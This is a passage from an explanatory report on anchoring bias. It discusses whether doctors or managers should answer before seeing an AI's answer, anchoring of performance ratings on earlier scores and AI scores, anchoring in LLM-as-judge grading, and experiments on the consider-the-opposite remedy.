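| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | AI-first ahead by 3 points, possibly by chance |
| Spillner and colleagues | 67% | 73% | 73% for both orders combined |

The five comparisons were poorly suited to showing a benefit from having the person answer first, because none used an AI that was less accurate than its users, and that is when answering first should help most. A hospital can't assume that its AI is at least as accurate as its staff, because the AI may do worse on the hospital's patients than on the ones its developers used for testing.

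The formula assumes that answering first reduces the AI's influence by the same degree whether the AI is right or wrong. This has some support, since Cusacovich and colleagues found that seeing the AI's suggestion raised agreement by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. But if answering first also helps doctors recognise the AI's mistakes, it will work better than the formula predicts. And if Spillner's result holds more widely, k can be negative, which means that answering first makes people follow the AI more.

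The figures from the veterinary experiment don't depend on that assumption. The AI-first group was 2 points more accurate when the AI was right and 4 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those estimates are correct, the two orders would be equally accurate with an AI that was right two-thirds of the time, and AI-first would be more accurate only with a better AI.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, though they are rarely equally harmful. In the example with 100 patients, having the doctor answer first prevented two mistakes and caused four. Suppose the two it prevented were clots that the AI had labelled "pneumonia", and the four it caused were cases of pneumonia that the doctor treated as clots. Treating pneumonia as a clot can do harm, since the patient goes without antibiotics and takes drugs that can cause bleeding. But if missing a clot is, on average, more than twice as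 harmful as that, the human-first workflow is better for the patients even though it produces more wrong diagnoses.

A hospital could vary the order from patient to patient. Spillner and colleagues suggest testing a workflow that asks people to answer first only when the AI's confidence is low. Doctors are most likely to be more accurate than the AI in those cases, provided that its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. They would soon learn that being asked to answer first means the AI is unsure, which is useful to know.

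To choose an order well, a hospital needs to know how accurate its doctors are without the AI, which an AI-first workflow never records. Spillner and colleagues therefore see the human-first workflow as a way to study how people's judgment complements an AI's, even if a hospital or firm later shows the AI's answer first. A hospital could start with a human-first period, follow up the patients on whom doctor and AI disagreed, and find out which was right more often and whose mistakes did more harm.

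## Do earlier scores and AI scores anchor performance ratings?

A firm may never learn what rating an employee deserved, whereas a hospital can often find out later whether a patient had a clot. The manager has seen only part of the employee's work and must rate it on a scale with no natural units. Managers usually know another number, such as last year's rating or the employee's self-rating, and some now also see an algorithm's score. The clearest evidence that such numbers pull ratings toward them comes from anchors unrelated to AI.

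### Last year's rating

In *Cognitive Biases in Performance Appraisal* (2017), Bellé, Cantarelli and Belardinelli tested managers and other employees in the Italian public sector. Participants imagined rating a subordinate who had met most of her goals, had good relations with colleagues and had shown moderate creativity in suggesting improvements. They read that they had given her either 51 or 91 out of 100 the year before. They then considered whether this year's rating should be lower or higher than last year's, and chose a rating.

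Both groups read the same description of this year's work. The average rating was 71.07 after a 51 and 88.47 after a 91, a very large effect (Cohen's d of 1.21). The anchoring index is

(88.47 − 71.07) ÷ (91 − 51) = 17.40 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.44.

So every 10 extra points last year added more than 4 points this year. The result doesn't seem limited to Italy. In *Designing to Debias* (2020), Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues found an index of 0.46 among British public employees and also tested a remedy.

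Nobody in the Italian experiment rated the employee without seeing a previous score, so we can't use the index to determine which anchor had the larger effect. If raters would have given her about 80 based on the description alone, both anchors shifted the ratings by similar amounts, but if they would have given her 87, nearly all of the difference came from the previous score of 51.

Last year's rating is also evidence about this year's performance. An employee who "met the majority of goals" may have met 55% of them or 95%, and a reader who knows she earned a 91 last year can reasonably guess it was closer to 95%. Some of the 17 points may therefore reflect sound inference rather than anchoring.

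### When managers could not see self-ratings

In many firms, employees rate themselves before their managers rate them. In *Can Gender and Race Dynamics in Performance Appraisals Be Disrupted?*, Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal studied a firm that sells financial services in more than 20 countries. Its managers normally see the self-ratings before giving their own, but in 2016 they didn't. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of time in their working paper, while Harvard Kennedy School attributes it to a software fault in its summary of the version published in 2025. The change was unplanned, and employees rated themselves about as highly in 2016 as in the other years studied (2015, 2017 and 2018).

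The firm uses a scale from 1 to 5, and employees tend to rate themselves higher than their managers do. If self-ratings act as anchors, hiding them should lower the managers' ratings and weaken the correlation between the two sets of ratings. In 2016, managers did give lower ratings on average, and the correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.46 in the other years.

Managers' ratings matched employees' self-ratings almost as closely when managers couldn't see the self-ratings, so most of the agreement in ordinary years probably came from managers and employees judging the same work.

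Managers could still look up their own ratings from the year before, and they may have relied on them more when the self-ratings were missing. The correlation between a year's ratings and the previous year's was 0.43 in 2016 and 0.38 in other years. Bohnet and colleagues don't know which managers looked up old ratings. They also had only one unusual year to study, and something else about 2016 might have lowered ratings. But something like a bad year for the firm wouldn't easily explain why managers' ratings moved away from the self-ratings and closer to the previous year's ratings.

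The 0.38 is also a rough guide to how much weight last year's rating deserves. If ratings are equally spread out in both years, the best prediction from last year's rating alone changes by 0.38 points for each point of difference in that rating. Someone who also has a description of this year's work should usually adjust less. The participants in Italy had such a description, and their ratings changed by 0.44 points, which suggests that they gave the old score too much weight. The comparison is loose, however, because the firm used a much coarser scale and real employees differ in ways that a short vignette leaves out.

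### Did hiding self-ratings narrow the gaps?

Women at the firm gave themselves lower ratings than men gave themselves. If managers anchor on self-ratings, hiding the self-ratings from them should raise women's ratings relative to men's. The table shows average ratings in the ordinary years for employees who had disclosed their race, calculated from Bohnet and colleagues' published regression results.

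| Employees | Self-rating | Manager's rating |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 3.59 | 3.28 |
| White women | 3.52 | 3.30 |
| Men of colour | 3.57 | 3.22 |
| Women of colour | 3.43 | 3.17 |

Hiding the self-ratings left the gender and race gaps almost unchanged. One reason is that managers already rated White women and White men about equally when they could see the self-ratings, even though White women rated themselves lower. Men of colour rated themselves almost as highly as White men did, but managers still rated them lower, so hiding the self-ratings couldn't remove the race gap. That gap was widest in the United States, where 22% to 28% of Black employees would have needed a rating one point higher to close it.

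The gender gap in self-ratings, 0.14 points on the five-point scale across all employees, was also too small for anchoring to have much effect on the gap in final ratings. Even if managers had followed self-ratings as closely as the Italian participants followed last year's score, anchoring would have added only 0.44 × 0.14 = 0.06 points to the difference between men's and women's final ratings.

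New employees had no previous rating for managers to rely on. Among them, women of colour received higher ratings when managers couldn't see self-ratings, matching their White colleagues, while men of colour received the lowest ratings. Harvard Kennedy School presents this as one of the main findings, but the working paper calls it only suggestive. There were few new employees, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time.

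So an anchor can affect ratings without explaining why one group is rated lower than another. A firm that wants to know whether hiding a score would narrow a gap should first check whether the gap appears in that score. The same applies to AI scores.

### When an algorithm recommends the rating

UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers evaluated an imaginary employee. An algorithm scored the employee's relationships with customers. The researchers randomly gave each manager a high or a low recommended rating. About 60% of the managers who received the high rating used it, compared with about 42% of those who received the low one.

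Managers who worried more about damaging their relationship with the employee were more reluctant to use a low rating. Doubts about the algorithm's technical quality didn't explain the difference. Managers have long tended to avoid low ratings because they have to defend them to the employee and then keep working with her.

The researchers tried two ways of giving managers more control. Some could adjust the algorithm's final score, which made them no more willing to use a low rating. Others could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback, and 63% of them used the low rating, about the same share as used the high one. These managers felt they understood how the algorithm worked, and the researchers think this is why they accepted the low rating. Neither kind of control made a difference when the rating was high.

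Simple anchoring doesn't predict this pattern. It should pull ratings toward the number, high or low, whether or not the manager likes the result. Anchoring also shifts what a manager thinks or writes, while these managers were choosing whether to use the algorithm at all.

Average ratings can hide the difference between managers who all move halfway to the AI's number and managers who either adopt it or ignore it. The table compares these two groups for the analyst whose manager would give her 60 without help, when the AI recommends either 80 or 40. Managers in the second group adopt or ignore the AI's number at the rates in the experiment.

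| | AI recommends 80 | AI recommends 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Everyone gives 70 | Everyone gives 50 |
| Selective use | 60% give 80 and 40% give 60, for an average of 72 | 42% give 40 and 58% give 60, for an average of 51.6 |

The anchoring index is 0.5 in the first group and 0.51 in the second, so a researcher would need the individual ratings, not just the averages, to see that the groups behave differently. Anchored managers give ratings between their own view and the AI's, while selective users give either their own rating or the AI's. Selective users also move further up (12 points) than down (8.4 points).

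A manager can reject an AI's rating and still be influenced by it. If she rejects the AI's score of 40 but gives the analyst 55 instead of the 60 she would otherwise have given, the low score has influenced her, but a count of managers who used the algorithm would not include her. The percentages from this experiment therefore measure how willing managers are to use an AI's rating, not how much it influences those who reject it.

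The distinction matters when a firm looks for a remedy. A manager who has anchored on an 80 thinks about 70 is the right score for the analyst's work. Pointing out missed deadlines might change her mind. A manager who ignores a 40 to avoid conflict may already know that the work was poor, and more evidence would not make the conversation with the analyst easier.

### AI advice alongside last year's score

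A manager who uses an AI will often have to reconcile her own first estimate, the AI's recommendation and last year's rating. Lee, Woo and colleagues studied this combination with companies instead of employees, in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (2022). Business students in South Korea graded the creditworthiness of 30 companies on a scale from 1 (best) to 20, using 18 facts about each, such as its assets and sales. The AI used the same facts and was more accurate than the students, with a typical error of about two and a half grades.

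The students always gave their own estimate first. They then saw the AI's estimate and had to say whether they would accept its advice and change their answer. Only those who said yes could revise. In the first experiment, 122 students did not see the previous year's grade. In the second, another 135 saw that grade before making their first estimate.

Students accepted the AI's advice in 1,308 of 3,660 decisions (36%) when they didn't have last year's grade and in 1,212 of 4,050 (30%) when they did. They were more likely to accept the advice when the AI's grade was far from theirs, but this tendency was weaker when they had last year's grade.

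Accepting the advice didn't mean adopting the AI's grade. Lee and colleagues measured how far the students moved:

relative dependence on the AI = distance moved from the first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)

A student who starts at grade 10, sees a 14 from the AI and settles on 11 has moved one grade toward the AI's grade and is still three away, so her dependence is 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25. Among students who accepted the advice, those who started further from the AI's grade moved a smaller share of the way toward it. This effect was stronger when students had last year's grade, although the researchers had expected it to be weaker.

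Lee and colleagues think the students stayed partly anchored to their first estimates after seeing the AI's. This made them less accurate, since students who moved closer to the AI's estimates did better. But the students may have been right to be cautious in the second experiment. If last year's grade was 10 and the student also estimates 10, an AI estimate of 14 conflicts with two pieces of evidence. A company's credit grade may well change little in a year, and if so, the old grade deserved considerable weight.

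The comparison also involves two separate experiments, and having to say yes before changing anything may have discouraged small revisions. The results are most useful as a warning that a manager who has seen an AI's score may be anchored on several numbers at once, and that the AI's score may not be the strongest anchor.

### Are AI raters lenient too?

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested whether the language model GPT-5-mini shares the habits that distort managers' ratings. They first asked it to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. On a standard scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", the model gave about 60% of them the middle rating and hardly ever used the lowest two.

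This might be justified if few people who run such companies are unsatisfactory, so Rilke and Sliwka also told the model to give the lowest rating to the worst 20% of these executives. It gave that rating to only 0.2% of them, or about one person, and to 0.8% when asked to rate five executives at a time. They suggest that the model reproduces the politeness of its training texts, in which people seldom say very negative things about leaders.

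GPT-5-mini did much better when performance was easier to measure. In an earlier experiment, workers typed out text from hard-to-read images, ten to a page, for ten pages. Human raters saw how a worker had done on one page and estimated the percentage correct across all ten pages. They gave ratings almost 10 points higher when they knew the rating would determine the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini received the same information, but mentioning a bonus did not change its ratings. Its errors were about 9 points smaller than the human raters' without a bonus and about 13 points smaller with one.

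The model's ratings followed a simple formula almost exactly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

A worker who got three out of ten right on the page therefore received a rating of about 36, roughly halfway between her 30% and the average worker's 42.5%. A perfectly rational rater would give a similar rating, because one bad page may be partly bad luck. Here a rating should move by half a point for every point in the number supplied, so an anchoring index of about 0.5 isn't proof of bias by itself.

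Rilke and Sliwka never showed the model an earlier score, so its lenient ratings of chief executives aren't an anchoring effect. But a manager who sees such ratings could anchor on them. Suppose she would give one analyst 40 and another 80 on her own, and a lenient AI gives them 65 and 80. If she moves halfway towards each of the AI's scores, she gives them 52.5 and 80. This shrinks the difference between them from 40 points to 27.5 and makes the weaker analyst less likely to hear that anything is wrong.

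### Do AI raters anchor on earlier scores?

Companies increasingly use language models to grade texts written by other models, and the grading prompt sometimes includes the score from a previous round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, it also stated that the text was a revision and gave the attempt number and the earlier score. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark and kept the text the same across conditions.

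Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this information. Their average drops ranged from 0.03 to 0.71 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest drop, and GPT-4.1's was 0.41. Drops of this size can matter near a pass mark. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 with GPT-4.1.

It is less clear that the number itself shifted the ratings. For one story, GPT-4.1 responded nearly the same way whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text. The researchers also always showed the earlier score and the attempt number together. A condition that only called the text a revision usually lowered scores by less.

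Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1, using a single summary. They either told the model to assess each criterion step by step before scoring, or warned it to disregard earlier scores and details about revisions. The last column of the table shows how much the model's score rose for each extra point in the earlier score, a form of anchoring index.

| Instruction | Score without earlier score | Score with earlier score | Drop | Rise per point of earlier score |
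|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 | −0.01 |

Reasoning step by step worsened the results on both measures. After the warning, it no longer mattered whether the earlier score was high or low, but the overall drop was as large as before. The comparison with no anchor therefore shows that the warning didn't work, although an index that compares only high and low anchors would suggest that it had. The average score stayed just above the pass mark only because the warning also raised the score the model gave without any earlier information.

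The warning worked better with categories. In a second test, GPT-4.1 sorted messages from a real business into three classes, and the researchers compared its answers with human labels. They gave it a wrong earlier label for 219 messages that a previous system had classified correctly. Its accuracy on these messages fell from 76% to 68% with the ordinary instruction, but only to 74% with the warning. Step-by-step reasoning didn't clearly help. On 222 other messages, which the previous system had got wrong, showing GPT-4.1 the wrong label reduced the share it corrected from 22% to 11%.

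The study didn't involve rating staff, and its models are no longer the newest. It still shows that a firm can't assume its AI's rating is a second opinion if the AI has read last year's rating or the manager's own draft. The chatbot in Everett's trial seems to have been anchored by physicians' diagnoses in the same way. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving earlier scores out where possible. This loses no information when the scores are random, as in the experiment, but a real rating from last year may contain something useful. A firm could instead let the manager weigh last year's rating and keep it from the AI, so that it isn't counted twice.

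### Should the manager rate first?

None of these studies varied whether a manager saw an AI's rating before or after giving her own. The students who graded companies always answered first. The financial firm hid self-ratings from managers for a year instead of showing them later. Harvard Kennedy School suggests that firms could withhold self-ratings until managers have submitted an initial rating, but the 2016 results don't show how managers would revise their ratings after seeing the self-ratings.

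The case for having managers rate before they see an AI's score is therefore extrapolated from other findings. Earlier scores pull later ratings toward them, and in some studies of diagnosis people followed the AI more when they saw its answer first. But the effect of order varied in size across the diagnostic studies, and sometimes in direction. A manager who rates first may also already be anchored on last year's rating.

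How much a manager gains by rating first depends on how her accuracy compares with the AI's, as it did for doctors. The typing experiment suggests that when a firm has good counts of output and knows how employees' results are distributed, an AI can be the better judge, so rating first could do harm. When the work is hard to measure, as with the chief executives, an AI may give nearly everyone a middling or good score. A manager who knows the work well then has more to lose by seeing that score first.

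A human-first workflow also records selective use of the AI, which is useful whether or not it makes ratings more accurate. Humphreys recommends that firms look for patterns in when managers override an algorithm. Suppose a manager first gives two analysts 60 each, and the AI then recommends 80 for one and 40 for the other. If she raises the first to 80, leaves the second at 60, and does much the same with the rest of her team, the firm can see that she accepts the AI's scores only when they are higher than her own.

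## Does considering the opposite reduce anchoring?

A manager who gave an analyst last year's score already knows it when she rates the analyst this year. For an anchor like that, it is too late to change who answers first, and a remedy has to work on someone who has the number in mind. Consider-the-opposite is meant for this situation. Most experiments that use it against anchoring follow much the same steps:

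1. The person sees the case and the anchor, for example an analyst's record and a score of 80.
2. She says whether the right answer is above or below the anchor.
3. She gives one or more reasons why the anchor may be wrong. The researchers usually tell her which kind to look for, such as reasons why 80 might be too high.
4. She gives her own answer.

A comparison group skips the third step, giving reasons. The method has reduced anchoring if the gap between answers given after a high anchor and after a low anchor is smaller among people who gave reasons than in the comparison group.

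The manager might write that the analyst missed two deadlines and that a client sent back a report. If selective accessibility is right, the anchor of 80 had kept her from thinking of these facts.

### Why not just ask people to be fair?

The method comes from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). The paper was about people's tendency to overlook possibilities at odds with what they currently believe, a failing the philosopher Francis Bacon had described, and not about anchoring. It reported two experiments with 150 participants in all. One was about how people judge new evidence on a social issue, the death penalty. Someone who supports it may be quick to accept a study in its favour and to find flaws in a study against it. The other was about how people test an impression of someone's personality. A person who suspects that a stranger is outgoing may ask him about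 parties and never about evenings at home.

The researchers prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either with direct instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They asked others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the plain request did. The plain request, if anything, made it clearer what the researchers wanted, so eagerness to please them is unlikely to explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that most people think they are already being fair, so asking them to be fair doesn't tell them to do anything differently.

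Warnings about anchoring have a similar record. Mussweiler and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Wilson and others in which telling people about the effect, and which way it would pull them, did not weaken it. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite an attempt to educate public employees about the bias, which also failed. In 2021, Kroworsch and colleagues repeated an experiment on anchors that people generate themselves, from Epley and Gilovich's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006). They found evidence that a warning does not change how far people adjust.

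Someone who heeds a warning about anchoring still has to guess how far the anchor has moved her estimate and then correct by that amount. Mussweiler and colleagues argue that considering the opposite is easier because it requires knowing neither the size nor the direction of the distortion. They are right about the size, but the claim about direction is more doubtful. Someone looking for reasons against an anchor of 80 has to decide whether to look for reasons it is too high or too low. In most of the experiments, the researchers made that decision for the participants.

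An early study of a strategy similar to consider-the-opposite in diagnosis looked at hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one would have predicted it. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient turned out to have a clot may think she would have put the chance at 70%, when she would have said 40%. Arkes and colleagues (1988) tested the strategy on clinicians' estimates, and Mussweiler and colleagues report that it reduced the bias. But those clinicians knew the outcome and were trying to reconstruct an earlier opinion, so considering reasons against the outcome couldn't lead them to treat a patient wrongly. A doctor who argues against an unconfirmed diagnosis may end up rejecting a correct one.

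### What is a used car worth?

Mussweiler and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether considering the opposite reduces anchoring, with 60 mechanics and car dealers in Germany who had more than five years' experience. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to their garages and dealerships. He said that his girlfriend had dented the car and that he wanted to know its value before deciding whether to repair it. With the car in front of them, he gave the experts its age and mileage, then told some that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and others that he thought it should sell for about 5,000.

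Each expert first said whether the owner's figure was too high or too low. Half then gave their own estimate. Before the other half gave theirs, the experimenter mentioned that a friend had called the figure too high (if it was 5,000) or too low (if it was 2,800), and asked for arguments against the figure.

| Owner's figure | Average estimate without reasons | Average estimate after reasons |
|---|---|---|
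| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

Giving reasons reduced the gap by two-thirds, lowering the anchoring index from 0.47 to 0.16. Each of the four groups had only 15 experts, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, but chance alone would produce a reduction this large only about 4% of the time.

The researchers considered whether the experts were just being polite. A mechanic may not want to tell a customer that his car is worth far less than he thinks, but may feel free to say so when asked what is wrong with the price. Politeness doesn't explain why estimates also rose after the low figure, since an owner wouldn't be offended to hear that his car is worth more.

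A bigger problem is that only the experts who gave reasons heard that the friend had called the figure too high or too low. A second opinion might move an estimate in either direction even without reasons. The evidence that the reasons themselves changed the estimates is weak. Experts who gave more reasons against 5,000 marks tended to name lower prices, but the correlation could be due to chance, and those who already thought the car was worth little would naturally have had more reasons to give against that figure. Among the experts who argued against 2,800 marks, there was no clear relation between the number of reasons and the price.

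We can also roughly check the estimates of the car's value for accuracy, which is rare in this research. An independent expert had said that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and charge 4,500. When the experts gave reasons, the average estimate after the low figure moved towards that range, but the average after the high figure moved out of it. Taken together, the two averages moved closer to the car's value if that value was below about 3,480 marks, and further away if it was higher. The experts agreed with one another more when they gave reasons, but we can't say that they were more accurate.

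There seems to be no direct replication of this experiment. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, includes a preregistered study of 1,968 people in which attempts at debiasing weakened anchoring. This supports debiasing in general more than considering the opposite in particular.

### Do reasons remove the anchor or push against it?

Reasons could bring estimates closer together in two ways. They might fill in what the anchor left out, so that the person's estimate ends up roughly where it would have been without the anchor. Or they might push her estimate in whatever direction they point, whether or not the anchor had moved it. In the second case, reasons against an accurate anchor would make her estimate less accurate.

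In their second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students how likely Chancellor Helmut Kohl was to win the next German election, and how likely Oskar Lafontaine was to be nominated to run. Each student considered a figure of 80% for one question and 20% for the other, which the researchers said they had picked at random. Some students then wrote three reasons why the events would happen, some wrote three reasons why they would not, and some wrote none. The table shows how many standard deviations the average answer was above or below the overall average for the question.

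| Anchor | No reasons | Reasons why it would happen | Reasons why it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.37 | +0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.39 | +0.12 | −0.67 |

Reasons why an event would happen raised the estimates after both anchors, and reasons why it would not lowered them after both. The gap between estimates after the two anchors did not reliably change from column to column, so the reasons seem to have moved estimates up or down rather than reduced anchoring. Students who argued against an 80% anchor ended up lower (−0.26) than students who argued against a 20% anchor (+0.12), so the reasons more than offset the anchors. With about ten students in each group, that reversal may be due to chance.

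Chapman and Johnson's (1999) results in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* fit the first possibility better. In the spring of 1993, they asked 172 students how likely it was that the United States would send troops to the former Yugoslavia for military action within a year. The students first considered an anchor of 30% or 70%. Those who gave no reason answered 29.5% on average after the low anchor and 53.5% after the high one, a gap of 24 points. The gap was only about 6 points among students who wrote one reason that contradicted the anchor. It was about 17 points among those who wrote one reason that agreed with it, which did not differ reliably from 24.

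Giving a reason that agreed with the anchor did not widen the gap, although it should have if reasons simply moved estimates in the direction they supported. Chapman and Johnson concluded that people already have such reasons in mind, so asking for one adds nothing. The German students did respond to reasons that agreed with the anchor, perhaps because they had to find three. A person who has just read "70%" may already have one supporting reason in mind but need to search for two more.

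The American result also suggests that people don't treat the request merely as a hint about the right answer. If they did, a request for reasons why the army would go in should have been as good a hint as a request for reasons why it would not.

Chapman and Johnson repeated the test with anchors that should have been obviously uninformative. Students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, treated them as a percentage, and estimated the chance that a Republican would win the 1996 presidential election. When students did not consider a reason first, each extra point in the anchor raised the estimate by 0.31 points. When they first considered one reason that contradicted the anchor, the increase was 0.11 points and could have been due to chance.

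Both experiments excluded students who were asked for a reason but didn't write one. The comparison groups weren't asked for a reason, so nobody in them could be excluded this way. If the anchor most influenced the students who couldn't think of a reason against it, excluding them would make considering the opposite look more effective than it is.

In another experiment, Chapman and Johnson measured how long people looked at each feature of an apartment. The 24 students said how much rent they would pay for apartments, each shown on a computer next to a very good or very bad one that served as the anchor. They had to move the cursor over a box to read about an apartment's location, appearance or safety. Students who had to name the feature on which the two apartments were most alike spent longer on the best feature of the apartment they were pricing when the anchor was good, and longer on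 its worst feature when the anchor was bad. A comparison group asked a neutral question did the same. Students who had to name the feature on which the apartments differed most did the reverse, and the anchor had no reliable effect on the rents they offered.

The question about differences directs attention to differences, so the task itself partly explains the looking times. The neutral group's pattern is more informative, because nobody had told those students to look at what resembled the anchor. It fits the idea behind selective accessibility, although *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) casts doubt on the theory itself.

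If listing reasons against a score shifts a judgment even when the score had no influence on it, the strategy can make a good judgment worse. Suppose an AI's score of 80 has raised a manager's rating by 10 points, and listing reasons against it lowers the rating by 7. She ends up 3 points too high, which is an improvement. If the 80 hadn't influenced her, the same reasons would leave her 7 points too low. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment if the person wrongly believes that something has influenced her.

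### How many reasons?

Asking for more reasons against the anchor may not work better than asking for fewer. Nagtegaal and colleagues report that in work on hindsight bias by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), asking for two reasons reduced the bias but asking for ten did not.

The usual explanation is that people notice how hard it is to think of reasons, as well as the reasons themselves. A manager who quickly thinks of two reasons why 80 is too high may conclude that it probably is. If she has to find ten, she may get stuck after four and decide that the case against 80 must be weak, even though she has found twice as many reasons.

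This is consistent with the finding in the garages that experts who gave more reasons against 5,000 marks tended to name lower prices. Those experts stopped when they ran out of reasons, so nobody made them feel they had given too few.

The difficulty of finding reasons against an anchor can also be useful information. The car experts gave an average of 2.67 reasons against the high figure but only 1.33 against the low one, which was much closer to their own estimate of the car's value. Someone who can't find anything wrong with an anchor has some grounds for thinking it is about right. A fixed quota makes the difficulty harder to interpret. Nearly anyone can find two faults in an employee's year and nearly everyone will struggle to find ten, so neither result is much evidence about whether an 80 is too high.

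Nagtegaal and colleagues tested their scenarios in six informal consultations with academics and public employees, asking for three reasons each time. The first two came easily but the third took longer, so they asked for two in their experiment. They advise others to work out the number case by case. That seems wise, because Sanna's evidence concerns hindsight, and none of the anchoring experiments discussed here compared different numbers of reasons.

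### Ratings and deadlines in the British public sector

Nagtegaal and colleagues then ran a much larger test. They recruited 1,221 British public-sector employees, including managers, through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Nearly two-thirds worked in education or health care, and about 31% were managers. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a high or low anchor, with or without a request for reasons, and gave everyone two tasks.

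One task was the scenario that Bellé and colleagues used in Italy, in which a manager rates a subordinate after seeing last year's rating of 51 or 91. In the other, participants imagined running the public relations office of a medium-sized municipality. They set the maximum number of working days staff could take to answer citizens' emails, after considering whether the limit should be more or less than 2 days, or more or less than 90.

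Half the participants had to write two reasons before answering. Those who had seen the 91 wrote why it might be too high for this year's performance, and those who had seen the 51 wrote why it might be too low. The deadline instructions worked the same way.

| Task and anchor | Average without reasons | Average after two reasons | Size of change (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after 91 | 88.24 | 81.56 | 0.76 |
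| Rating after 51 | 69.69 | 71.73 | 0.23 |
| **Gap in ratings** | **18.55** | **9.83** | |
| Deadline after 90 days | 23.73 | 19.00 | 0.26 |
| Deadline after 2 days | 3.69 | 5.20 | 0.43 |
| **Gap in days** | **20.04** | **13.80** | |

The gap between the anchors shrank by

(18.55 − 9.83) ÷ 18.55 ≈ 47% for the ratings, and

(20.04 − 13.80) ÷ 20.04 ≈ 31% for the deadlines.

The anchoring index fell from 0.46 to 0.25 for ratings and from 0.23 to 0.16 for deadlines. All four averages moved in the expected direction, and none of the changes is likely to be due to chance, even by the stricter standard the researchers used because they were making several comparisons. This is a substantial effect for a strategy that takes a minute or two and needs no training, although more than half of the original gap remained in both tasks.

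Bellé and colleagues had also run the deadline task in Italy, where the gap was about 21 days, almost the same as in Britain. Cohen's d was much smaller in Italy (0.41, compared with 1.37) because it divides the gap by the spread of the answers, and the Italians' answers varied far more. The Italians also set deadlines about 30 days longer on average. Freedom of information laws may be part of the reason, since Britain has long allowed most public bodies 20 days to answer a formal request, while Italy had only just introduced a limit of 30.

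Most of the improvement in ratings came from people who had seen the 91. Their average fell by 6.7 points, while the average among people who had seen the 51 rose by only 2. Nagtegaal and colleagues suggest that the method works best against high anchors, perhaps because these seemed more extreme. The deadline results only partly support this. Measured in days, the method reduced the effect of the high anchor more than that of the low anchor. But the change after the low anchor was larger relative to the spread of the answers, and the average deadline there lengthened by about 40%.

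Managers and other employees responded differently. The percentages in this table are calculated from the averages that Nagtegaal and colleagues published for each group.

| | Gap without reasons | Gap after two reasons | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by managers | 20.8 points | 8.8 points | 57% |
| Ratings by other employees | 17.5 points | 10.4 points | 41% |
| Deadlines set by managers | 15.4 days | 13.3 days | 14% |
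| Deadlines set by other employees | 22.0 days | 14.1 days | 36% |

After considering 90 days, managers who gave no reasons set an average deadline of 19 days, compared with 26 for other employees. Giving reasons hardly changed the managers' average but lowered the other employees' average to about the same number. Giving reasons may have made little difference to managers because they already knew that 90 days was far too long. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and each group had fewer than 100 managers, so another study may not find the same differences between managers and other employees.

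### Did the ratings become more accurate?

The experiment establishes that ratings moved. Whether they moved to a better place is much harder to say.

The instructions also hinted at which way the anchor was wrong. Some participants told to "list two reasons why 91 might be too high" may have lowered their rating because of the hint alone. There was no group that read the hint without writing reasons, which would have separated the two effects. Chapman and Johnson found that reasons in agreement with an anchor made little difference, which is some evidence that such requests do more than hint. Nagtegaal and colleagues also raise the possibility that having to write down reasons makes people feel accountable, which might change their ratings whatever they write.

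The researchers chose 51 and 91 to lie on either side of the rating most people would think the employee deserved. A firm that shows managers last year's ratings doesn't know whether each one is too high or too low for this year, so it wouldn't know which instruction to give. If an employee got a 91 last year and deserves a 95 this year, asking her manager why 91 is too high will make the new rating less accurate.

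As in Italy, nobody rated the employee without seeing an anchor. The table shows how far the averages would have been from possible unanchored averages of 75, 80 and 85.

| Average without any anchor (assumed) | After 91: no reasons → reasons | After 51: no reasons → reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | +13.2 → +6.6 | −5.3 → −3.3 |
| 80 | +8.2 → +1.6 | −10.3 → −8.3 |
| 85 | +3.2 → −3.4 | −15.3 → −13.3 |

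If people would have said 80 on their own, two reasons nearly eliminated the effect of the 91 but barely reduced the effect of the 51. If they would have said 85, the reasons turned a slight overestimate into a slight underestimate of the same size. The gap falls by 47% in every row, so we can't use it to tell which of these happened.

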